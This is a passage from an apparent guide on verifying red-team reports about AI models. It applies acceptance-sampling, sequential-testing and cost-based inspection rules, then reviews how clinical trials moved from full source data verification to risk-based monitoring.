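A commissioner who follows the 10 percent rule checks far too few findings in a short report and more than 140 too many in a very long one. The square-root rule is closer to the formula's results for long reports, because the share of findings to check shrinks as the list grows, but it still gives far too few checks for short ones.

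Pharmaceutical Technology's *The Square Root of N Plus One Sampling Rule* (2003) warned manufacturers about the rule's inadequacies, but Torbek defends it as statistically valid. For a batch of 1,000, the rule gives a sample of 33. Z1.4, a widely used American standard, gives almost the same number, 32, at an inspection level common for less critical materials. If no defects are allowed in the sample, both plans have a 95 percent chance of accepting a batch in which about 0.15 percent of items are defective.

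Torbek is right that anyone can calculate the properties of the square-root rule. But the comparison concerns nearly perfect batches, and a commissioner worries more about bad ones. The finite-batch formula gives a commissioner who checks 33 of 1,000 findings about an 18 percent chance of accepting a report with 50 invalid findings. That risk may be acceptable for a cheap raw material, but it is more than three times the 5 percent used here, and the rule doesn't let the commissioner choose a lower one.

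A commissioner that wants this level of protection from an easily remembered rule could check 59 findings, or all of them if there are fewer. This is slightly more than necessary for reports of a few hundred findings, but it is always enough.

### The price of rejecting on one invalid finding

The plans so far have an acceptance number of zero, which allows the smallest samples but will lead a commissioner to reject many good reports. Suppose two of 200 findings are invalid, a rate of 1 percent. The chance that a sample of 51 includes neither is 149/200 × 148/199, or about 55 percent. The commissioner would therefore reject this report about 45 percent of the time, even though its invalid rate is one-fifth of the tolerable limit.

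A plan that allows one invalid finding in the sample has to include the probability of drawing exactly one. The general formula adds up the acceptable outcomes:

P(accept) = sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of 200 findings are invalid, the commissioner needs to check at least 78 to keep the chance of accepting the report under 5 percent when allowing one invalid finding in the sample, and at least 101 when allowing two. The table gives the probability of acceptance under each plan for reports of different quality.

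| Invalid findings among 200 | Check 51, allow none | Check 78, allow one | Check 101, allow two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 55% | 85% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 49% | 68% |
| 6 | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Each column gives points on an operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of accepting a batch against its true quality. An ideal curve would stay at 100 percent up to the tolerable limit and then drop to zero, but the commissioner can get that only by checking every finding. With a sample, the probability of acceptance falls gradually as the number of invalid findings rises. All three plans give the same protection against a report with ten invalid findings, but they differ in how often they reject better ones. Allowing one invalid finding in the sample lowers the chance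 of wrongly rejecting a report with two invalid findings from 45 to 15 percent, but requires 27 more checks.

Those extra checks may reduce the total number needed, depending on what happens after a rejection. Dodge and Romig assumed that someone would then inspect the rest of the batch. If the commissioner does this with a 200-finding report in which two findings are invalid, the plan with 51 checks takes about 117 checks on average, because it so often leads to a full review. The plan with 78 checks takes about 96. Dodge and Romig found the same pattern in a batch of 1,000 with a tolerable limit of 3 percent and a usual defect rate of 0.45 percent. A plan that allowed no defects in a sample of 75 required an average of 340 inspections, while one that allowed two in a sample of 170 required 205. Their method picks the plan with the fewest inspections on average, which is the best plan only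 if every check costs about the same and errors add no further cost.

A full review is also usually the right response when a commissioner rejects a red-team report. A report with 15 invalid findings out of 200 still contains 185 real failures of the model, which the commissioner would lose by discarding it. After rejecting a report, the commissioner should stop taking the unchecked findings on trust and either check them itself or return the report for the evaluator to substantiate.

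The tolerable limit also has to suit the quality the commissioner expects. At the starting guess of 10 percent, a 200-finding report contains 20 invalid findings. A commissioner that tolerates only 5 percent would reject nearly every such report under any plan in the table, so it could skip the sampling and ask for better evidence. Dodge and Romig likewise advised manufacturers to study past inspection results before introducing sampling, because if the usual quality is too poor, most batches end up fully inspected and the plan probably isn't worth having.

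A commissioner who can tolerate more errors can use a more lenient plan. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for a buyer who wants to accept most batches of 500 that are 5 percent defective and reject most that are 15 percent defective. The buyer checks 51 items and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective. A batch that is 5 percent defective passes about 96 percent of the time, and one that is 15 percent defective passes about 20 percent of the time. To reject batches that are 8 percent defective just as reliably, the buyer has to check 226 items, almost half the batch. A commissioner therefore has to check far more findings when the acceptable and unacceptable error rates are close together.

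### Checking in two stages

Many reports are so good or so bad that a small sample would be enough to decide whether to trust them. Dodge and Romig's double sampling therefore starts with a small sample. The inspector accepts the batch if that sample has very few defects, rejects it if it has many, and draws a second sample only if the number falls in between.

Under one possible two-stage plan for the 200-finding report, the commissioner first checks 60 findings at random, accepting the report if all are valid and rejecting it if two or more are invalid. If exactly one is invalid, the commissioner checks another 22 and accepts the report only if all of those are valid. A report with ten invalid findings then has a 4.9 percent chance of acceptance. A report with two invalid findings is rejected about 15 percent of the time, much as it would be under the single plan with 78 checks. But the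 two-stage plan needs only 60 checks when every finding is valid, an average of about 69 when two are invalid, and never more than 82.

The savings in industry were similar or larger. Dodge and Romig report that, over the most useful part of their tables, double sampling generally required over 10 percent less inspection than single sampling, and sometimes as much as 50 percent less. They also warn that interruptions and extra handling frequently cancel this advantage. A commissioner might similarly have to rebuild a test environment that its staff had already taken down, or hire a specialist for a second week.

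They also noticed that people tend to favour any plan that gives a marginal batch a second chance. The second chance is safe only if it was part of the plan from the start. Suppose the commissioner chose the "check 51, allow none" plan, found one invalid finding, and then decided that 22 more clean checks would make up for it. A report with ten invalid findings would then be accepted about 9 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, because the improvised second stage gives it another chance to pass. The sound two-stage plan starts with 60 checks to offset that extra risk.

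### Checking one finding at a time

Taken to its limit, this approach means deciding after every check whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. Abraham Wald developed the theory for testing military equipment during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two hypotheses about the batch. One might be that 2 percent of findings are invalid, in which case the commissioner would gladly accept the batch, and the other that 10 percent are, in which case it would want to reject it.

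The commissioner keeps a running score called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the bad hypothesis divided by their probability under the good one. The score starts at 1. A valid finding has probability 0.90 under the bad hypothesis and 0.98 under the good one, so each valid finding multiplies the score by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. An invalid finding has probabilities 0.10 and 0.02, so each one multiplies the score by 5.

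Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* gives the stopping limits. The inspector accepts the batch when the score falls below β/(1 − α) and rejects it when the score rises above (1 − β)/α, where α is the accepted risk of rejecting a good batch and β is the accepted risk of accepting a bad one. With both risks at 5 percent, the limits are 1/19 (about 0.053) and 19.

In an invented example, the commissioner checks a report of 2,000 findings in random order, and only the twelfth finding is invalid.

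| After check | Invalid so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.39 | Continue |
| 12 | 1 | 1.96 | Continue |
| 35 | 1 | 0.28 | Continue |
| 55 | 1 | 0.050 | Accept |

If the twelfth finding had been valid, the commissioner could have accepted the report at check 35. If the twentieth and twenty-fourth findings had been invalid as well as the twelfth, the score would have reached about 21 at check 24, and the commissioner would have rejected the report then.

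The commissioner can write out the stopping points in advance instead of calculating the score during the work, because the two limits are parallel straight lines on a graph of invalid findings against checks. With these settings, the commissioner accepts the report after 35 checks with no invalid findings, 55 with one or 75 with two. It rejects the report if the second invalid finding comes within the first 5 checks, the third within the first 25 or the fourth within the first 45. Each further invalid finding raises both limits by about 20 checks.

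A fixed sample with the same two risks would need just under 90 checks. The sequential test takes about 50 on average if 2 percent of the findings are invalid, and between 30 and 40 if 10 percent are. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error risks has a lower average at either rate. Reports with invalid rates between these two need the most checks, because their results tend to stay between the two lines. Armitage notes that even then, the average is below the equivalent fixed sample size in many practical situations.

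A run can still be very long. Wald suggested setting a maximum and choosing the more suitable decision if the score has reached neither limit by then, although this changes the error risks unless the maximum is high. The method also requires quick results. A commissioner that reruns prompts can look at each result before starting the next, but one that sends transcripts to an outside virologist would wait days for each verdict and is better off sending them in one or two batches.

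BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard, recommends its plans for an isolated batch only if the batch is large and the expected share of bad items is well below 10 percent. Many red-team reports don't meet one or both conditions. The commissioner can still test sequentially if it calculates the score from the finite-batch formula. To test whether 4 or 20 findings are invalid in a report of 200, it could then accept the report after 32 valid findings in a row instead of 35.

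### What acceptance says about the unchecked findings

After accepting a report, the commissioner will act on findings that nobody on its staff has looked at. *Acceptance Sampling* warns against the illusion that "if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect". If one finding in a 200-finding report is invalid, the report passes the 51-check plan three times in four with that finding still in it.

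The commissioner can make a weaker statement. If it checked 51 of 200 findings at random and all were valid, a report with ten or more invalid findings would have produced that result less than 5 percent of the time. In statistical terms, the commissioner has 95 percent confidence that at most nine of the 149 unchecked findings are invalid. Nine is 6 percent of the unchecked findings, slightly more than the 5 percent limit, because this percentage leaves out the 51 findings already found valid.

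This is an upper limit, not an estimate. Dodge and Romig stress that their method uses the number of defects in a sample to decide what to do with the batch rather than to estimate its quality. After a clean sample, a commissioner should not report that "95 percent of findings are valid", because the true figure may well be higher. A report with no invalid findings always gives a clean sample, and one with two invalid findings among 200 does so more than half the time.

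An accepted report also does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being good, because that chance depends on how many bad reports arrive. Suppose that of 100 reports with 200 findings each, 90 contain ten invalid findings and ten contain none. The 51-check plan has a 5 percent risk of accepting each bad report, so the commissioner would accept all ten perfect reports and, on average, four or five of the bad ones. About 30 percent of the accepted reports would then be bad. If only ten of the 100 were bad, the share under the same plan would be about half a percent.

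The result also applies only to the list from which the commissioner drew the sample. It does not guarantee anything about the same evaluator's next report, although a series of results can justify lighter or heavier checking later. Because the result concerns the share of invalid findings, it does not show whether any particular finding is valid. If a single unchecked finding would be the reason for holding back a release, the commissioner should check it directly, whatever the sample showed. Dodge and Romig made a similar exception for factory inspection, where characteristics vital to the working of the product might not be suitable for sampling if it was feasible to inspect every piece.

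## When is a check worth its cost?

Conventional error limits such as 5 percent don't reflect what a mistake would cost the commissioner. A commissioner that can even roughly estimate what its checks and mistakes cost can minimise the total cost instead of the number of checks. In some cases, the cheapest plan involves no sampling.

### The price of a check and the price of a mistake

Expert time is often the largest cost of a check. Dang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.5 hours on flaws with manual steps, which comes to $550 at an assumed $100 an hour. Computing costs almost nothing for a one-line prompt, but for an agent it can cost as much as the expert. A single run of 100 million tokens would cost $500 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The commissioner may also have to keep an old model version running or find reviewers with a security clearance. Fully testing a finding about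 a biological protocol could mean producing the hazardous material, which may be illegal as well as expensive, so the commissioner has to settle for an expert's reading of the protocol.

If the commissioner accepts a finding of a failure that isn't real, it pays for a needless fix. Two weeks of an engineer's time cost $8,000 at the same hourly rate, and the total rises if the fix is a filter that blocks legitimate users or if the finding delays a release. If the commissioner dismisses a real failure, the weakness stays in the product, where it may do no harm or may lead to deaths.

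The developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while much of the harm from a dismissed failure falls on users and third parties. A University of Copenhagen report on industrial inspection, *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* (1961), notes that a cost can look negligible in the short run to someone who considers only the producer's side or only the consumer's. A commissioner that counts only its own expenses will undervalue checks that protect other people.

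The dollar figures from here on are illustrations. A commissioner can replace them with its own.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for inspecting incoming parts in *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it. Adapted to red-team findings, the rule uses the cost of checking one finding (k1), the cost of relying on one invalid finding (k2), and the share of findings that are invalid (p).

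Relying on an unchecked finding costs p × k2 on average. Checking it costs k1, and if it turns out to be invalid, the commissioner drops it at no further cost. Checking is therefore cheaper when

p × k2 > k1, or p > k1/k2

In a factory, someone also has to replace each defective part, but that adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out.

If a check costs $500 and relying on an invalid finding costs $8,000, checking breaks even when 6.25 percent of findings are invalid (500/8,000). At the starting guess of 10 percent, each unchecked finding costs $800 on average, so each check saves an average of $300. A commissioner with 200 findings should spend $100,000 to check them all, because relying on them unchecked would cost an average of $160,000. At 2 percent, each unchecked finding costs an average of $160, which is less than the price of a check, so the commissioner should check none.

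Under these conditions, every check has the same expected saving, so the best choice is to check either the whole list or none of it.

Deming's examples show that a low error rate does not by itself justify skipping checks. A television maker tested every integrated circuit for $0.30, although only 0.015 percent were defective and each defective one cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1 percent, so it wasted almost $18 on every set of 60 circuits. A department store had mistakes in 0.1 percent of its transactions. Checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05 percent and the cheapest policy was to check everything.

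A commissioner could also avoid paying for a check by dismissing a finding unexamined. If 10 percent of such findings are invalid, nine in ten dismissals would leave a real failure in place. Dismissal is then cheaper than a $500 check only if leaving a real failure in place costs less than fixing it plus about $556 ($500 ÷ 0.9).

### Objections to the rule

SPC for Excel lists four assumptions: the buyer is dealing with a single kind of part, the buyer tests the finished product before it leaves, replacements are available, and the finished product fails the test if and only if the part was bad. The defect rate must also be stable. For a commissioner, the equivalent conditions are that all findings cost the same to check and the same to get wrong, checks are reliable, the commissioner knows p, and the total cost of mistakes is the sum of their individual costs.

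The test of the finished product matters because it lets a manufacturer correct wrong estimates. A television maker eventually finds its bad circuits and can learn from its repair records how many there were and what they cost. A commissioner that builds a filter against a nonexistent failure may never discover that the filter was unnecessary, so a wrong guess about p or k2 can last for years.

The costs of separate findings also can't always be added together. Suppose a report contains ten findings, any one of which would be enough to hold back a release. To decide whether to hold it back, the commissioner can check them one at a time and stop as soon as one holds up. If 10 percent of findings are invalid, there is a 90 percent chance that one check will be enough. Deming's rule would require checking all ten, because it treats each finding as if it caused its own delay. The commissioner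 may still want to check the rest before paying to fix them.

Papadakis, an industrial inspection specialist, compared the rule with several factory cases in 1985. The factories' practice matched the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule favored it. But the rule assumes that the supplier's process is monitored continuously, so that no batch comes from a period when the process was out of control. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In several of these cases that didn't happen, even over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

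Even when the rule calls for no inspection, SPC for Excel advises buyers to keep inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The Copenhagen report similarly objects to choosing plans by cost alone, because if the cheapest plan involves no sampling, the buyer has no ongoing check on its assumptions about quality. A commissioner that stops checking because p was 2 percent last year would not notice if p rose to 20 percent.

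The cost of a mistake can also be the hardest number to find. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "simple and logically unimpeachable" but says the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess. Most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, and the cost grows the further the part travels before someone notices the defect.

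Deming himself warned against accepting the result of such a calculation too readily. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes a factory where the calculated optimum was 60 items per inspector per day, so few that the company would have struggled to find enough inspectors. The statistician suggested better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, and after a trial period the optimum had tripled. A commissioner can similarly make checks cheaper by requiring complete files in the contract. If that cuts the price of a check from $500 to $150, the break-even rate falls from 6.25 percent to about 1.9 percent, and checking everything becomes worthwhile even for a fairly good report.

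### What a sample is worth when the invalid rate is unknown

Checking a sample of the findings can help a commissioner decide whether the rest are worth checking, but only if it doesn't already know p.

Suppose a commissioner has 200 findings from a new evaluator, which it thinks is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each finding has a 2 percent chance of being invalid if the evaluator is careful and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. Checking a finding still costs $500, and relying on an invalid one still costs $8,000. The average invalid rate is 11 percent, so under Deming's rule the commissioner would check everything, for $100,000. Relying on everything without checking would cost $176,000 on average.

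If the commissioner knew whether its evaluator was careful or careless, it would rely on a careful one, at an expected cost of $32,000, and check every finding from a careless one, at $100,000. Those costs average $66,000, compared with $100,000 for checking every finding regardless, so knowing the evaluator's quality is worth up to $34,000. Checking a sample of findings can capture part of that value.

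A valid finding is 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, times as likely to come from a careful evaluator as from a careless one. An invalid finding is ten times as likely to come from a careless one. Starting from even odds, ten valid findings in a row raise the odds that the evaluator is careful to 1.225^10, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88 percent. If one of the ten is invalid, the probability is 38 percent. The commissioner should rely on the remaining findings once the probability exceeds about 76 percent, because the expected invalid rate is then below 6.25 percent.

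To choose a sample size in advance, the commissioner can calculate the expected total cost of checking n findings and then either relying on the rest or checking them all:

Expected cost = 500n + (200 − n) × (500 − 170A + 550B)

A is the probability that a careful evaluator's report passes, and B is the probability that a careless evaluator's report passes. Compared with checking the remaining findings, relying on a careful evaluator saves $340 per finding, and relying on a careless one loses $1,100 per finding. The formula uses half of each amount because an evaluator is equally likely to be careful or careless.

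| Findings checked first | Rely on the rest if invalid findings number at most | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always rely | $176,000 |
| 10 | 0 | $84,800 |
| 17 | 0 | $80,200 |
| 27 | 1 | $75,300 |
| 37 | 2 | $74,500 |
| 60 | 4 | $76,700 |
| 100 | 7 | $83,000 |
| 200 | Nothing left to rely on | $100,000 |

The expected cost is lowest at 37 checks. A 38th would cost about $36 more than it would be expected to save. With 37 checks, a careful evaluator's report passes 96 percent of the time and a careless one's about 1 percent. Any number of checks from 27 to 60 keeps the expected cost within about 3 percent of the lowest. Checking no findings, or only a few, is much more expensive.

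Under the same assumptions, the best sample is 22 findings for a report of 60 and 74 for a report of 2,000. A longer report justifies a larger sample because the decision affects more unchecked findings, but the sample grows more slowly than the report. Similarly, the sample size in the Copenhagen report's plans rises with the logarithm of the batch size when batches are large.

The same report shows that sampling has value only when the break-even rate lies between the possible quality levels. If the careless evaluator's invalid rate were 5 percent, relying on the findings would be cheapest whichever evaluator the commissioner had hired, and no sample could change that decision. A long record of good work also makes sampling less useful. In Baudin's example, a supplier has delivered a million parts with three defective, and the next batch of 1,000 has a 99.6 percent chance of being free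 of defects. Inspecting 510 of them and finding no defects raises the chance only to 99.8 percent. With a new evaluator, however, the first few dozen checks supply most of what the commissioner knows about it.

The starting probabilities are guesses. According to the Copenhagen report, few companies used such methods, partly because precise information about quality and costs was hard to obtain. The report suggests guarding against a bad guess by choosing the cheapest plan that also keeps one of the error risks within a fixed limit, such as a consumer's risk of 10 percent. The 37-check plan already meets that limit easily. A more recent proposal, *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024), lets the producer and the consumer each start from their own assumptions about quality. This would suit outside evaluations, where the evaluator usually knows much more than the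 commissioner about how carefully it reviewed its findings.

The commissioner should also keep the sample results separate from the decision based on them, because the costs may change. *Practical Meaning of the Bayesian Decision Making Approach to Acceptance Sampling* shows that new economic conditions can call for the opposite decision on the same sample. Suppose the commissioner finds two invalid findings in its sample of 37. The expected invalid rate for the rest is about 3.4 percent, and the commissioner relies on them without checking. If a launch date is then set that raises the cost of each invalid finding to $20,000, the break-even rate falls to 2.5 percent, and the commissioner should check the rest after all.

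### When a mistake could be catastrophic

Acting on an invalid finding can do far more damage than wasting effort on an unnecessary fix. Suppose an evaluator reports that an agent leaks customer records only when its email tool is switched on. The commissioner disables the tool and releases the product, but the agent also leaks records through its web browser. The evaluator found a real leak but was wrong that it happened only through email, and relying on that claim left customers exposed.

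Nobody can price such a mistake precisely, so the table keeps the cost of a check at $500 and shows how the cheapest policy changes with k2.

| Cost of relying on an invalid finding | Break-even rate | If 2% are invalid | If 10% are invalid | If 20% are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25% | Check none | Check none | Check none |
| $8,000 | 6.25% | Check none | Check all | Check all |
| $50,000 | 1% | Check all | Check all | Check all |
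| $1 million | 0.05% | Check all | Check all | Check all |

If the invalid rate is somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, the commissioner needs to estimate it more precisely only when k2 is between $2,500 and $25,000, or 5 to 50 times the price of a check. Above that range, it should check everything, whether a disaster would cost $1 million or $100 million. Below that range, the checks cost more than they save. The rule is therefore more useful than Baudin's objection suggests, because a commissioner that cannot put a number on k2 can often still tell whether it is above or below the range.

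A small chance of disaster can move a finding across that range. If an invalid finding usually costs $8,000 but one time in a thousand leads to a $10 million accident, the average cost is about $18,000 and the break-even rate falls to 2.8 percent. If the accident happens one time in a hundred, the average cost is about $108,000 and the break-even rate is below half a percent. The commissioner cannot measure chances this small and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It should therefore calculate whether a check is worth its cost at both the lowest and highest chances it considers plausible, and check the finding if the check is worth its cost at the highest chance and is affordable.

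High stakes also justify better checks. If 2 percent of reports are invalid and trusting an invalid one costs $1 million, a fully reliable check is worth up to $20,000, enough to hire an outside specialist or rebuild a test environment. A company that could not survive the loss has reason to pay more, because the $20,000 figure averages the loss over many reports, and a single mistake would bankrupt the company.

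### Acting before the check is finished

A check takes time, and a real failure can do harm in the meantime. For a grave finding, the commissioner should therefore decide separately whether to act now and whether to verify. A temporary measure is worth taking when

v × h > m

where v is the probability that the finding is true, h is the harm that the measure would be expected to prevent during the check if the finding is true, and m is what the measure costs over the same period.

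Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot already on sale gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and a qualified chemist needs ten days to check them. Blocking the topic for those ten days would cost $200,000, at $20,000 a day in lost business and refused legitimate questions. If the finding has a 90 percent chance of being true, the block is worthwhile when the expected harm over that period, if the finding is true, exceeds about $222,000. If the chance is only 25 percent, the threshold is $800,000. A one-in-a-thousand risk of a billion-dollar attack is an expected harm of $1 million, which would justify the block in either case.

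The threshold changes less than fourfold between a finding that is very probably true and one that is probably false, while reasonable estimates of the harm could differ a thousandfold. The commissioner should therefore spend its first hours estimating for itself how bad the failure would be and who could exploit it. The evaluator's severity grade may be inflated, as the top grades were in Kwon's experiment.

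Acting before the check makes most sense when the commissioner can easily undo the measure, for example by lifting a block, restoring a tool or resuming a postponed release. Retraining the model or withdrawing it permanently should usually wait for the check, because the commissioner could recover little of the expense if the finding proved false. Waiting can also be better when the check takes an hour and the temporary measure takes two days to install.

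Once the block is in place, every day of checking costs $20,000 if the finding is false, so the commissioner has good reason to pay the chemist extra for a faster answer. The commissioner should also decide at the outset what result would lift the block and who has the authority to lift it. Otherwise, a temporary block may become permanent without anyone having checked whether the failure was real.

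## What did clinical trials learn from checking less?

For decades, many sponsors of clinical trials tried to check all of their trial data. A sponsor is the organisation responsible for a trial, such as a drug company or a university, and it depends on other people's work, as a commissioner of red-teaming does. As the expense grew, some sponsors began to check less, and researchers measured what those sponsors lost by doing so. Comparable experiments on red-team reports do not seem to exist, so the trials are the closest evidence on what happens when a buyer of data checks only part of it.

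### From the bedside to the database

A large trial recruits patients at many hospitals and clinics, known as sites. Doctors and nurses keep a medical record of what happens to each patient. Someone at the site then copies the values the trial needs, such as a blood test result or a date of death, onto a case report form. The data from the form goes into the sponsor's database, which the statisticians use for their analysis.

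In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) identify copying from medical records as the step with the highest error rate in data processing. The traditional remedy is source data verification, whose earliest reported use dates from 1746. A monitor working for the sponsor travels to the site, compares the medical record with the study form, and asks the site to correct or explain any value that doesn't match.

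Verification shows only that the trial data match the original record. If a nurse misread a patient's blood pressure and recorded the wrong number, the data will still match. Hamidi and colleagues warn against the common assumption that verified data must be correct. In red-teaming, the nearest equivalent is to compare a reported transcript with the developer's server logs. A match would show that the exchange took place, but not that the evaluator judged it properly.

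Full verification became customary largely because of fraud and a vague rule. According to *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), on-site monitoring has been standard since the 1990s, at least in industry trials, because of several prominent fraud cases and the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6. After one fraud, in a US network of breast and bowel cancer trials, the National Institutes of Health tightened its monitoring requirements. The original guideline called for on-site monitoring before, during and after a trial but was not specific about its form. Many sponsors settled on checking every value, which protected them from criticism that they checked too little.

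Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes up 46 percent of on-site monitoring time and accounts for 25 to 40 percent of a trial's cost. Some of the sources for these estimates are at least 20 years old, so the current shares may differ.

### What full verification changed

A British trial of treatments for advanced cancer recruited 533 patients at 75 centres. Near the end, its managers decided to verify all the important data for every patient, and monitors entered the results in a database separate from the trial's ordinary one. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues ran the trial's analysis on both databases for *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (2012).

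The monitors found 29 deaths that were missing from the original database and different dates for 13 others. Two of those dates were off by a year, one in each treatment group. Verification barely changed the main result. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of the two groups, was 1.18 with or without it, and the difference in survival fell just short of statistical significance both times. The errors were spread about evenly between the groups, so they added noise without favouring either.

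Tumour shrinkage, which doctors judge from scans, was less stable. After verification, the odds ratio in favour of the experimental treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67, so the treatment still looked better, but by much less. The original and verified databases disagreed on 62 of the 460 scans that both had classified, and another 160 scans had a result in only one of them. The 1.67 figure may also be wrong, because the monitors missed 35 scans that the original database contained. They also missed four ineligible patients whom the trial team had already identified.

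Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest protecting a subjective outcome like this one by tracking missing scans and having an independent committee read the scans without knowing which treatment the patient received. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous is more like reading a scan than copying a date, so the unstable result is more useful to a commissioner than the stable one.

The researchers also checked deaths by matching patients against the national registry. They estimated that this cost about £2,000, compared with £21,000 for verifying survival data at the sites. The hazard ratio was again 1.18. They could not confirm a few of the deaths in the registry, but it listed one that was missing from both trial databases, and its records did not depend on anyone involved in the trial.

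Larger collections of trials also show few corrections. In 2014, TransCelerate, a consortium of drug companies, published an analysis of 1,168 studies in which verification led to corrections in a median of 1.1 percent of the data. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* (Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues, 2021) cites this figure but points out that the analysis did not separate critical corrections from trivial ones, so it does not show how many of the errors mattered.

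The most expensive test came from I-SPY COVID, a trial of 11 drug treatments in 1,111 patients with severe Covid-19. Monitors could not visit hospitals at the time, and the trial's designers concentrated on getting the data right at entry. Staff completed a short daily checklist of likely complications, and at 15 sites software eventually copied laboratory results and medications directly from the hospital's records. After the trial had closed its treatment arms, a US government funder demanded retrospective verification anyway.

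*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of source data verification for 333 patients. Monitors checked 340,532 data fields, which led to changes in 1,234 of them (0.36 percent). Nine patients' recovery dates moved, typically by two days, and the checks uncovered two unrecorded adverse events. No conclusion about any drug changed. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or almost $5,000 per changed field.

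Abbasi and colleagues go somewhat further than their evidence when they argue that their approach could eliminate manual verification. The sites and monitors chose which patients to verify, so the checked records may have had fewer errors than the rest. Ten of the 11 treatments had also already failed to show the large benefit the trial was designed to detect, and moving nine recovery dates by a few days was unlikely to reverse that.

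Checking can take far less time if monitors check only critical data. In a trial of children undergoing heart surgery, monitors verified 106,749 critical data points in 365 hours, or about 12 seconds each. The I-SPY exercise took almost 11 minutes per field, although its total includes travel, meetings and answering queries. *Assessing the impact of risk-based data monitoring on outcomes*, a 2024 analysis of the children's trial, found errors in 3.1 percent of the checked data overall and in more than 10 percent for two secondary outcomes. The checks barely changed the trial's results, and simulating less verification also made little difference.

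### What sponsors do instead

Most alternatives are called risk-based monitoring. Before the trial starts, the sponsor identifies its critical data, meaning the values on which patients' safety and the main result depend. These usually include consent, eligibility, the primary outcome and serious adverse events, but might not include a patient's height. Monitors then verify the critical data for some or all patients and spend little time on the other data.

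The sponsor also estimates how likely each site is to make mistakes. In the Japanese diabetes trial that Kondo and colleagues studied, monitors scored sites every month on 17 items covering critical processes, data quality, and staffing and facilities. Low-risk sites already known to the sponsor moved to partial verification. Monitors visited them every three months instead of monthly, verified one patient's data completely, and mainly checked consent and eligibility for the others.

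The trial had only 67 participants at 11 sites. Sites with full verification had 24.3 corrections per participant, and those with partial verification had 21.8. On-site work for each participant who completed the trial took an average of 11.99 hours with full verification and 9.67 hours with partial verification. Kondo and colleagues describe this as a 30 percent reduction, but the drop between the two averages is 19 percent.

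At the end of the trial, monitors verified everything they had skipped and corrected no critical data. That is encouraging, but the sponsor had picked sites it already trusted for lighter checking, so those sites might have done well under any system. Monitors also had to return one of them to full verification after central checks and the monthly scores exposed a problem there.

Central monitoring means examining the data from all sites together, without visiting them. A statistician might notice that one hospital reports hardly any side effects, or that its blood pressure readings vary less than real ones do. This can catch fraud that site visits miss, because someone who invents a patient can also invent a medical record that matches the trial data. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a European stroke trial in which one site had fabricated data on 438 patients. Central methods identified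 the fabrication after on-site monitoring had failed to.

Trials can also use warning signs to decide which sites to visit more often. Under the protocol for CIRCUIT, a trial of treatments for people starting drugs that suppress the immune system, monitors normally visit each site every six months. *Comparison of immunity-boosting regimens for COVID-19 upon initiation of immunosuppressive therapy (CIRCUIT)* lists the reasons to visit every six to eight weeks instead, such as very fast recruitment, ineligible patients, or an unusually high or low adverse event rate.

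Monitors can check more records during a visit if they find problems. In TB-CAPT, a tuberculosis trial in Mozambique and Tanzania, monitors randomly pick three to five of the participants who joined the trial at each clinic since the last visit and verify all their key data. According to the *Study protocol*, they pick more if there are over five queries about any participant's records.

Regulators have encouraged this shift. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency published guidance that promoted risk-based monitoring. The 2016 revision of the international guideline, E6(R2), recommended it to every sponsor. According to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials, sponsors should take a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach" under the revision. They can rely on site visits, combine visits with central monitoring or,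 if they can justify it, use central monitoring alone.

The newest version, E6(R3), has a set of principles and two annexes, one for traditional trials and one for decentralised trials and other newer designs. The second annex became final on 3 June 2026. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, this structure lets sponsors adapt the requirements to each study's design and risks. Hamidi and colleagues note that under the FDA's guidance on electronic source data, verification may even become unnecessary when software transfers values directly from the health record.

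Trial sponsors have been slower to give up full verification of source records than to adopt other parts of risk-based quality management. *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Adams, Adelfio and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,889 trials that were under way in 2021. Of these, 88 percent used at least one element of risk-based quality management, most often a risk assessment. Only 27 percent of the trials that started in 2021 combined central monitoring with reduced checking of source records.

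### Lighter and full monitoring compared at random

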